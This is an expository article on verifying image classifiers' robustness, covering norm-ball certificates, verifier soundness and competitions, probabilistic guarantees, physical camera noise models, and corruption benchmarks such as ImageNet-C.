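# Robustness of image classifiers to realistic noise, and the limits of neural network verification

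## What a robustness verifier proves

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 50". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using parameters learned from labelled examples. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. But a camera in use produces images with sensor noise, motion blur, glare or fog, which the test images may lack. Researchers have also known since 2013 that tiny deliberate changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can change the label a network returns.

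A robustness verifier is a program that analyzes a neural network's arithmetic to try to prove that the network correctly classifies every image in a set specified in advance. Testing supports a weaker claim because it covers only the images tried, and the set usually holds far too many to try one by one. Most published proofs use a mathematically convenient set, in which each pixel may change slightly and independently of the others. Cameras do not alter images that way, and much of the disagreement over what such proofs are worth stems from this choice of set.

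### Local robustness as a formula

The network $f$ computes a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. For an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

The answer is correct while the margin is positive.

An error model is a statement of how an image may be altered. It can be a set of altered images, the perturbation set $S(x)$, or a probability distribution over them. The commonest perturbation set is the norm ball, which holds all images within a fixed distance of $x$. Under the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any single pixel, the ball of radius $\epsilon$ is

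$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i\}$$

so each pixel value may go up or down by as much as $\epsilon$, whatever its neighbours do. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Image files store them in 256 levels, hence radii such as 2/255, a change of two levels.

A classifier is locally robust at $x$ if

$$m(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

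An image in $S(x)$ that breaks this condition is a counterexample. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, expresses the same property as an optimisation problem, which is to find the lowest margin in $S(x)$ and check that it is above zero. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) instead compares the network's answer on the altered image with its answer on the original, not with the true label, so an image that the network consistently misclassifies counts as robust. The two definitions agree whenever the network's original answer is right.

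Local robustness concerns one image and its surroundings. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, give the example of a photograph of a car that should still be classified as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees (this perturbation set is not a norm ball). They found no agreed definition of global robustness, which covers all possible inputs. They also relay an argument that local robustness cannot hold everywhere unless the classifier is degenerate, because some images always lie next to the boundary where the classification changes. A verifier's proofs therefore cover only the images submitted to it and do not extend to new photographs.

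### An example with two pixels

Take an image with only two pixels, both at 0.5, and a classifier whose margin is

$$m(x_1, x_2) = 0.2 - |x_1 - x_2|$$

The unaltered image has margin 0.2. What happens under alteration depends entirely on the error model:

| Error model | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes independently by up to 0.05 | lowest margin 0.1 | robust |
| Each pixel changes independently by up to 0.15 | lowest margin −0.1 | not robust |
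| Both pixels brighten or darken together by up to 0.4 | margin stays at 0.2 | robust |
| A blur replaces both pixels by their average | margin stays at 0.2 | robust |
| Independent Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 | error in about 0.47% of draws | depends on the tolerated failure rate |

The counterexample in the second row is (0.65, 0.35), where the pixels differ by 0.30. The brightness change moves each pixel well over twice as far as the counterexample does but causes no error, because this classifier responds only to the difference between the pixels. Blur cannot cause an error either, because averaging shrinks that difference. In the Gaussian row, the difference between two independent noise values has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$. An error requires a noise difference of at least 0.2 in either direction, about 2.83 standard deviations, which happens roughly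 once in 214 draws.

So one network and one image give different verdicts, all of them correct. "Robust" without an error model attached is an unfinished sentence.

### Verdicts, and how far to trust them

A verifier returns "robust" if it finds a proof, "not robust" if it finds a counterexample, and "undecided" if it stops without finding either.

A verifier is sound if it never reports "robust" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides between "robust" and "not robust". *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey, describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. A user needs soundness, but an incomplete verifier is still useful as long as its users don't take "undecided" to mean "robust" or "not robust". Li and colleagues point out that a failure to certify may mean that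 the network is fragile or that the method is too loose to certify a robust one.

The brightness row shows how looseness arises. Suppose a verifier ignores the fact that the two pixels move together and lets each range over 0.1 to 0.9 separately. It has replaced the true set by an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains every value which can occur. The pixels may now differ by 0.8, so the verifier can guarantee only that the margin stays above −0.6 or so, and it proves nothing about a classifier that is perfectly safe under brightness changes. Had the bound come out positive, the proof would have been valid. (Real verifiers apply the same trade inside the network, layer by layer.)

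Verifiers also leave cases undecided when they run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for correctly proving or refuting the property, scores nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. In 2026 they began requiring the image to lie exactly inside the stated set. Under the earlier allowance for rounding, one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with an image slightly outside the set, and both could count as correct.

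A "robust" verdict has no such quick check, and a verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound. The competition's organisers counted 1 incorrect result for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems. They counted 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. Missing counterexamples are included in these counts. Some of the competition's problems have answers known in advance, to catch such bugs. The organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal, and until verifiers supply them, relying on a "robust" verdict means trusting the program that issued it.

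### Certified accuracy

Researchers summarize a verifier's results on a test set as certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves locally robust for a stated perturbation set. Ladner and colleagues give figures for several networks trained to be certifiable. One of them correctly labels 83.54% of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% at radius 2/255 and ran out of time on another 6.58%.

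*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) treats certified accuracy as a lower bound on the classifier's real robustness. If every image that timed out were robust, the figure for this network would be 72.62%. A wider version of the same network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images timed out, so its true figure could be as high as 74.61%. The published numbers therefore don't show which of the two is more robust. At 8/255, a separately trained network of the first design reaches 35.49% certified accuracy and only 57.19% ordinary accuracy, so how much can be proved depends heavily on the size of the ball.

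A certificate also applies only to the trained parameters that were verified, so a retrained network must be verified again. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed for training. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At radius 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks. Images without a proof after five minutes did not count as certified, so part of this spread may reflect how hard each network is to analyse rather than how fragile it is.

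### Three questions behind "robust to noise"

Everything so far concerns the worst case: whether the classifier fails on even one image in the set. A single counterexample, however rare, shows that it does. This is the right standard against an attacker, who will search for such an image.

Researchers who study weather and cameras have mostly asked the average question: how often do sampled corruptions cause an error? A corruption is a change that arises without an adversary, such as sensor noise, blur or fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as

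$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

where $f$ now stands for the classifier's answer. In words: draw a corruption $c$ from a collection $C$, with frequencies meant to approximate those of the real world, apply it to images from the data distribution $D$, and average the accuracy. Their benchmark simulates 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. No proof is involved. The result is a measured frequency, and it holds for the corruptions that somebody thought to simulate.

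The probabilistic question asks for a guarantee about a frequency: is the failure probability below a stated bound? Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, put it as whether

$$\mathbb{P}(m(X) > 0) \ge \eta$$

for a random altered image $X$ and a required probability $\eta$. The two-pixel classifier under Gaussian noise passes for $\eta = 0.99$ and fails for $\eta = 0.999$. A handful of trials would not reveal this: a test with 100 noisy copies of the image has a 63% chance of showing no error at all. Wang and Tsiotras answer the question by proof, as do Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, who compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. Other methods draw samples and attach a confidence level to the answer.

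"Probabilistic verification" has two meanings in the literature. In the survey by Li and colleagues, it means a method that checks the worst case but has a small chance of wrongly certifying. Wang and Tsiotras use it for a method that gives a certain answer about a probability.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) argues for a probability over a yes-or-no verdict because, once a counterexample exists, the verdict gives no idea of how robust the network is. For the two-pixel classifier, about 11% of altered images fail when the noise is uniform over the ball of radius 0.15, and about one in 10,000 fail when the radius is 0.101, but the worst-case verdict is "not robust" both times. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) adds that practical networks are unlikely to meet worst-case definitions, and that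 real inputs do not come from an adversary. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary in benign environments, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold.

A probabilistic guarantee requires knowing the noise distribution. If the standard deviation of the noise in the example doubles to 0.1, the failure rate rises from 0.47% to about 16%. A worst-case proof requires only the limits of the input set, not how often each input occurs. For ordinary sensor noise in a camera without tampering, the probabilistic question seems closer to what an engineer wants to know, but the answer is no more reliable than the noise measurements it is based on.

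### When a proof for one set covers another

Suppose that perturbation set $A$ lies inside perturbation set $B$. A proof of robustness for $B$ also covers $A$, and a counterexample in $A$ is also a counterexample in $B$. However, a proof for $A$ does not cover the rest of $B$, and a counterexample in $B$ disproves robustness for $A$ only if it lies in $A$.

A norm-ball proof at radius 2/255 covers every blur, shadow or noise pattern that changes no pixel value by more than two levels. A brightness change of more than two levels falls outside the ball, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The ball could be enlarged to contain the change, but in the two-pixel example this takes a radius of 0.4, or 102/255, and the larger ball contains many counterexamples in which one pixel brightens while the other darkens. None of these is a brightness change, so the failed proof doesn't show whether the classifier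 is robust to brightness changes.

The rule also has a probabilistic form. If a classifier is robust on all of $B$, its failure probability under any noise distribution is at most the chance that a draw falls outside $B$. The two-pixel classifier is robust for every radius below 0.1, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 leaves that ball in about 8.9% of draws. The proof therefore guarantees a failure rate of at most about 8.9%, although the true rate is only 0.47%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of pixels grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if each receives independent Gaussian noise, practically every draw moves at least one of them by more than two standard deviations. A proof for a ball of that radius would therefore guarantee only that the failure rate is at most almost 100%.

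## How camera noise differs from a norm ball

The noise in those calculations was Gaussian, equally strong at every pixel, and independent between pixels. Camera noise only partly fits that description. It arises in a series of physical and digital steps, which determine how strong it is, where in the image it is strongest, and whether errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated.

### From light to raw file

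A lens projects the scene onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements, one per pixel. Lens blur arises at this stage, and so does motion blur if the camera or subject moves while the shutter is open. Both spread the light from each point of the scene over several pixels before the sensor records it. Neither is strictly noise, because the same lens and movement produce the same blur every time.

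During the exposure, each element converts photons into electrons and collects them. Photons arrive irregularly even from a steady lamp, so two identical exposures give different counts. This variation is called shot noise, and Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* that even a perfect sensor would have it. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Heat also frees electrons without any light (dark current), and the readout circuits add random errors (read noise).

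*A second-order theory of texture for depth from focus* (2026) combines these steps in one formula for the recorded value $I$:

$$I = \min\Big(\Big\lfloor \tfrac{1}{g}\big(\min(P, P_{\max}) + Z_{\text{pre}}\big) + Z_{\text{post}} \Big\rfloor,\ I_{\max}\Big), \qquad P \sim \text{Poisson}\big((\zeta\Phi + D)\,t\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the light falling on the element, $\zeta$ the rate at which that light yields electrons, $D$ the dark current and $t$ the exposure time. $P$ is the number of electrons the element collects, and $P_{\max}$ is the most it can hold. $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ are the read noise before and after the amplifier, and $1/g$ is the amplifier's gain, which depends on the camera's ISO setting. The half-brackets round down to a whole number. The outer minimum represents clipping, which reduces any value above $I_{\max}$, the largest value the converter can produce,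 to $I_{\max}$.

A longer exposure collects more electrons, so shot noise shrinks relative to the signal until the bright areas clip. Halving the exposure time and doubling the gain keeps the picture equally bright, but the camera collects half as many electrons, so the relative shot noise rises by about 41%.

A faulty sensor element may output white or black regardless of the scene. Working elements also differ slightly in their response, and these differences persist from image to image. Camera firmware often removes errors that are fixed for a given sensor, according to *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020). These errors therefore matter mainly where that correction is missing or out of date.

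*Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) sorts all these sources by whether they depend on the light. Shot noise and uneven sensitivity depend on it, while read noise, dark current and rounding do not. The standard noise model has one term for each group.

### Noise that grows with brightness

Let $y$ be the noise-free brightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and $z$ the value the sensor records. In the Poisson-Gaussian model, the variance is

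$$\operatorname{Var}(z) = a\,y + b$$

where $a\,y$ is the shot noise and $b$ is everything that does not depend on the light. A Poisson distribution with a large mean looks much like a Gaussian, so engineers often use a Gaussian with this variance for both parts together. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, consider the match relatively good from a mean of about five upwards.

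If each sensor element holds 1,000 electrons at white and we ignore read noise, the count at white has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, or about 3% of the signal. At one-tenth of that brightness, the element collects 100 electrons with a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the signal. On the scale from 0 to 1, $a$ is 1/1000 and the noise falls from 0.032 to 0.010 as the pixel darkens, but the signal falls faster, so dark areas look noisier.

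Azzari and colleagues photographed two bananas against a dark background 30 times with a Samsung phone sensor at ISO 1250. They estimated $a = 0.004315$ and $b = 0.00005814$ from one of the raw images. In the shot-noise formula, that value of $a$ corresponds to only about 230 electrons at white.

| Brightness $y$ | Standard deviation, 1,000-electron sensor | Standard deviation, phone sensor |
|---|---|---|
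| 1 | 0.032 (3.2% of the signal) | 0.066 (6.6%) |
| 0.5 | 0.022 (4.5%) | 0.047 (9.4%) |
| 0.1 | 0.010 (10%) | 0.022 (22%) |
| 0.01 | 0.003 (32%) | 0.010 (101%) |

The repeated photographs test the fitted formula. At an average brightness of 0.3, the measured variance across the 30 shots was 0.0014, and the formula predicts 0.00135. At 0.95, the measured variance was only 0.0024, against a predicted 0.0042, because clipping cuts off the larger upward errors.

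Other work supports the model for ordinary light. Trussell and Zhang (2012), in *The dominance of Poisson noise in color digital cameras*, found that shot noise contributes most of the uncertainty in raw data from high-performance sensors. *Rawgment* (2022) uses the Gaussian version to generate training images for recognition systems, partly because the sum of two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so noise already in the source image is easy to account for.

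The values of $a$ and $b$ change with a camera's settings, though. In *Multiplexed Illumination for Classifying Visually Similar Objects* (2020), the shot-noise term changes with both gain and exposure time, and the read-noise term with gain only. *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) describes the usual calibration, in which an engineer photographs evenly lit surfaces, records frames for the sensor's baseline, and fits a line to the variances for each ISO setting. For video from an unknown source, these values are usually unavailable. A probabilistic guarantee for a deployed camera therefore requires a calibration that covers the settings the camera will use.

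Wei and colleagues report that a Gaussian with brightness-dependent variance approximates real noise well in daylight and moderately low light, but omits the stripes that appear in near-darkness. Their own model adds a random shift to each row of pixels and replaces the Gaussian read noise with a long-tailed distribution, in which large errors are more common. A failure rate of one in a billion calculated from Gaussian tails could be far too low for a sensor with such noise.

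### Steps that make neighbouring pixels err together

Raw noise can be nearly independent between pixels. Azzari and colleagues found no appreciable correlation in the phone images, and only mild row or column striping in a second sensor, the Foveon X3. Electrical coupling between neighbouring sensor elements can introduce some correlation. Most classifiers, however, receive images that have also gone through several processing steps, and the usual steps all mix neighbouring values, which makes their noise correlated.

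In most colour sensors, each element sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so it measures only one colour. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the surrounding pixels. A simple method sets the missing green value at a red pixel to the average of its four green neighbours. If the neighbours have independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the estimate has standard deviation $\sigma/2$ and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour. Demosaicing also spreads the error from a faulty element to nearby pixels, because their missing colours are estimated partly from its value.

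Denoising further correlates the noise in nearby pixels. If the camera replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it, the noise falls to a third. But horizontally or vertically adjacent squares share six of their nine pixels, so the remaining noise in adjacent pixels has a correlation of two-thirds. Practical denoisers adapt to edges and texture, so the correlation varies across the picture. JPEG compression then divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Each rounding error therefore adds a wave pattern across the whole block.

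Azzari and colleagues describe correlated noise as independent noise passed through a filter:

$$\eta = \nu * g$$

where $\nu$ is independent noise, $g$ is a small grid of weights and $*$ means that each output value is a weighted sum of nearby input values. In the averaging example, $g$ is a 3-by-3 grid of ninths. To include brightness, the noise can vary in strength before the filter or after it, and neither order allows an exact description of both the variance and the correlation. The discrepancy is small in smooth areas of the picture.

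Robustness tests still use independent Gaussian noise by default. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) justify it by its prevalence in real sensors and by the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many small independent errors is approximately Gaussian. Azzari and colleagues had already objected that the theorem supports a Gaussian error at each pixel but gives no reason to expect the errors to be independent between pixels or equally strong everywhere.

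Processing can reverse the relationship between noise and brightness. Cameras apply a tone curve that brightens shadows, and a common approximation raises the raw value to the power 1/2.2. The curve is steep near black and shallow near white, so it magnifies errors in dark areas and shrinks them in bright ones. For the phone sensor, the raw noise is 0.066 at white and 0.022 at one-tenth brightness. After the tone curve, it is about 0.030 at white and 0.035 at the darker level. An error model that is correct for raw noise would therefore be wrong for the finished picture unless it included the tone curve.

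### Measured against a norm ball

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 is a convenient test case. It amounts to about 20 of the 256 brightness levels, somewhat more than the phone sensor's raw noise at white. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains 150,528 values. If we ignore clipping, the Euclidean length of the noise (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is about

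$$0.08 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 31$$

and the largest change to any single value is typically near 0.37. A radius of 2/255 is 0.008. The standard deviation is ten times that radius, and the largest change is nearly fifty times.

A larger ball and a smaller picture make little difference. On a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 values stays within 8/255 with probability 0.305. All of them must do so for the noise to stay inside the L-infinity ball, and the chance of that is

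$$0.305^{3072} \approx 10^{-1584}$$

Half of all draws would fit in this ball only if the standard deviation fell to about 0.0085, or slightly more than two brightness levels.

A Euclidean ball large enough to contain the noise also contains images that a good classifier *should* label differently. In high dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies. For the 224-by-224 image it is 31.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a ball of radius 32 contains practically every draw. But that ball also contains images in which somebody has changed a 36-by-36 square by half the full brightness range, which would be enough to repaint a digit on a speed-limit sign. As with the ball enlarged to cover brightness changes, a failed proof would therefore not show whether the classifier tolerates sensor noise.

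The L-infinity ball ignores correlation between pixel changes. It includes fine checkerboard patterns that a 3-by-3 denoiser would largely smooth away, and it holds correlated changes to the same tiny per-pixel limit, although a camera can produce large correlated changes that leave the scene recognisable.

A norm ball also has the same limit for dark and bright pixels. For the phone's raw values, 8/255 is about four standard deviations of the noise at black but less than half a standard deviation at white. A verifier could use a separate limit for each pixel, in proportion to the noise expected there, and the set would still be a simple box. But the box would still have to be large. To contain 99% of noise samples on an image with 3,072 values, each limit would have to be about 4.65 standard deviations, or 0.31 for a white pixel on that sensor.

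Nor does a ball carry any probabilities, which is why a single counterexample settles the verdict however rarely noise would produce it.

### Why noise far outside the ball can be harmless

A linear classifier with two classes shows what separates dangerous changes from harmless ones. Write its margin as

$$m(x) = w \cdot x + c$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each pixel value and $c$ is a constant. The boundary, where the answer changes, is the set of images with margin zero, and the Euclidean distance from $x$ to it is $r = m(x)/\|w\|_2$.

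Now add independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The margin changes by $w \cdot \eta$, a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, which is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. The classifier errs if this sum falls below $-m(x)$, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m(x)}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. With $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.08$, the result is $\Phi(-6.25)$, about 2 in 10 billion. On a 32-by-32 colour image, the noise has a typical length of 4.4, nearly nine times the distance to the boundary.

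Only the part of the noise that points along $w$ affects the margin, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.08 however large the image is. The rest of the noise lies in the other 3,071 directions, which are all parallel to the boundary.

Unlike random noise, an attacker can choose to change every value in the least favourable direction. Changing each value by $\epsilon$ in this way lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If all weights are equally large, the image reaches the boundary at $\epsilon = 0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$, or 2.3 brightness levels. A verifier would therefore correctly report "not robust" at 3/255, even though random noise of 20 levels almost never causes an error.

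This tolerance depends on the noise being independent. Compare two classifiers, both at distance 0.5 from the boundary on a 32-by-32 colour image. Classifier A gives every value the same weight, so it judges the overall brightness. Classifier B uses positive weights in the top half and negative weights of the same size in the bottom half, so it compares the two halves. In each row of the table, every pixel value has noise of standard deviation 0.08:

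| Noise | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at every value | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 10 billion |
| One random shift for each row of pixels | 26% | 26% |
| One random shift for the whole image | 46% | 0 |

The two classifiers have the same smallest L-infinity counterexample, at 2.3 levels, so a norm-ball verifier gives them identical results at every radius. Neither the verifier nor a test with independent noise would detect that a random change of exposure severely harms one classifier but does not affect the other.

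### Random noise against worst-case noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, generalised the comparison. Let $r^*$ be the Euclidean length of the shortest change that alters the classifier's answer, and let $d$ be the number of pixel values. For a linear classifier and a change in one random direction, they proved that the length needed is of the order of

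$$\sqrt{d}\; r^*$$

with high probability. For a 224-by-224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 390. They also treated a mixed case, in which chance selects $m$ directions and an attacker combines them in the worst way. The required length is then about $\sqrt{d/m}\; r^*$. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, this is only ten times the worst-case distance, and even ten random directions cut the factor from 390 to about 120. Noise therefore doesn't need to be very adversarial to lose most of its harmlessness.

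The exact statement includes constants that depend on the required probability. With ten classes and a probability of about 98%, the formula for a single random direction gives a distance to the boundary of at least $0.22\sqrt{d}\; r^*$, or 12 times the worst-case distance $r^*$ on a CIFAR-10 image. The lower limit is the one that matters for safety. The corresponding upper limit is too large to be useful in practice, because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away.

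Neural networks have curved boundaries, and the result extends to them only if the curvature is small. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side without crossing it. The flatter the boundary, the larger the balls that fit, and the curvature is one divided by the smallest such radius over the whole boundary between two classes. Their condition is

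$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature, $r$ the distance to that boundary and $\zeta_2$ a constant of at least 1. For a single random direction in a 224-by-224 image, every fitted ball would need a radius of more than 750,000 times $r$. That is a very strong requirement. They did not measure $\kappa$, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, but drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The slices looked nearly flat except where boundaries between different pairs of classes meet. Curvature estimated from one set of slices satisfied the condition for $m$ around $d/1000$, which is still well short of a single direction.

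The formula is more accurate than its assumptions would suggest. Fawzi and colleagues compared the measured length with $\sqrt{d/m}\; r^*$ on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every $m$ from $d$ down to $d/100$. They also built a set of changes from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. An invisible combination of these changed a network's answer to "pineapple". This example suggests that a restricted set of changes can still contain small counterexamples when it is structured rather than random.

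Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to noise that more closely resembles a camera's. They asked how strong the noise must be before a fraction $\varepsilon$ of draws changes the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier with weights $w \in \mathbb{R}^d$ and noise drawn uniformly from an L-infinity ball, the tolerated radius exceeds the worst-case radius by a factor of order $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. This factor is $\sqrt{d}$ if all weights are equally large and about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ if they are random. If the classifier depends on only one pixel, the factor is 1, so it tolerates random noise no better than worst-case noise.

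For Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlation, the factor is of the order of

$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each pixel value and the covariance of each pair, scaled so that the variances add up to 1. Independent, equally strong noise again gives $\sqrt{d}$. For classifier A and a random shift of the whole image, the factor is 1, which is why that noise was so harmful. So the square-root rule holds for correlated noise only if the classifier is not especially sensitive to the patterns in which the noise varies.

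Franceschi and colleagues also weakened the flatness condition. They require the boundary to lie between two parallel planes near its closest point to the image, and they allow kinks, which many networks' boundaries have. On 200 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, they increased uniform noise until 1.5% of random draws changed the answer of VGG-19, a standard network. The noise strengths required agreed closely with their prediction. They also predicted that most photographs would keep their label under very coarse rounding, and confirmed this in a test on 8,000 images, where three bits, or eight levels, were often enough to preserve the label.

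Franceschi and colleagues imitated shot noise in one experiment by adding noise only to nearly white pixels, with variance proportional to brightness. On 30,000 images, they measured the noise strength at which 15% of draws changed the classifier's answer. Most results fell between $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}$ and $2\sqrt{d}$ times the worst-case distance, as predicted, but the classifier sometimes tolerated more noise than that on images with many white pixels. They suggest that this is because white areas are often background, which would violate the theory's assumption that the noise is unrelated to the directions in which the classifier is sensitive. On images where the bright area is the object itself, such as a white sign, the classifier could presumably tolerate less noise than predicted.

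These results explain the gap between random and worst-case noise, but they are not certificates. For deep networks, both teams estimated the worst-case distance with a search algorithm, which may miss a closer counterexample, and neither proved that the boundaries are flat. The tests also covered error rates of 1.5% and 15%, while a safety requirement might allow one error in a million. Noise samples that rare could reach parts of the boundary that the experiments hardly sampled.

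Despite the square-root rule, ordinary networks can still misclassify many noisy images. Many images lie close to a decision boundary, and at $\sigma = 0.08$ the linear formula gives an error rate of 11% for an image at distance 0.1 from the boundary. Kim and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs and tested 1,174 pretrained models. The accuracy of one small model fell from 78.4% to 30.5%, while that of a much larger one fell only from 85.8% to 76.6%.

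Part of the difference comes from how much a network averages. Kim and colleagues proved that averaging $k$ values divides the variance of independent noise by $k$, whereas taking the largest value, another common operation, introduces an upward bias. On noisy aircraft photographs, replacing the maximum with the average near the input of one network raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1%. The benefit shrinks when the noise is correlated. Averaging two adjacent pixels halves the variance of independent noise, but if a 3-by-3 denoiser has given those pixels' noise a correlation of two-thirds, averaging removes only a sixth of the variance.

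## Whether norm-ball robustness carries over to corrupted images

A proof for a small norm ball does not cover ordinary sensor noise, because the noise lies far outside the ball. Norm-ball robustness could still be a useful proxy for robustness in use if networks that resist tiny worst-case changes also cope better with noise, blur and fog. Some researchers think the proxy is sound, because errors under attack and errors under noise both reflect the distance to the decision boundary. Others think norm-ball robustness helps with fine-grained noise but can reduce accuracy in fog or at low contrast. The experiments behind both views date from 2019 to 2021, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but different teams found the same main pattern.

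### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most of these experiments use two collections of artificially corrupted photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

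Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Developers should not train on these corruptions, since the aim is to measure how a network performs on changes that were not in its training data.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the usual score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that the network mislabels under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

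$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error over the 15 corruptions, in percent. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 76.7 in 2019. On clean photographs it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so its advantage was smaller on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score from the *increase* in error over clean images. By that measure, ResNet was not really more robust than AlexNet.

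The large model in Kim and colleagues' 2025 test did well under Gaussian noise, so newer networks can do well on at least one of the 15 corruptions. This result doesn't show whether they also do well on the fog and contrast corruptions.

The choice of score can reverse a comparison. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared an ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C with one that had undergone adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm searches the norm ball around each training image for a damaging change and the network learns from the altered image. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but the mCE, here with the ordinary network as the baseline, got worse, from 100 to 108. The mCE divides the error rate on each corruption by the baseline's, so extra errors on a corruption that the baseline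 handles well count heavily. On shot noise the error rate fell from 32% to 17%, a ratio of 0.53, while on fog it rose from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.7.

Both collections also simplify how real images are corrupted. They add noise to finished photographs, so the noise lacks the correlation between neighbouring pixels that demosaicing and denoising produce. Their fog is a random cloud texture that, unlike real fog, does not thicken with distance. They apply corruptions one at a time, although a car at night may encounter rain, motion blur and sensor noise together. The average score weights all 15 corruptions equally, although corruption robustness is defined using their real-world frequencies.

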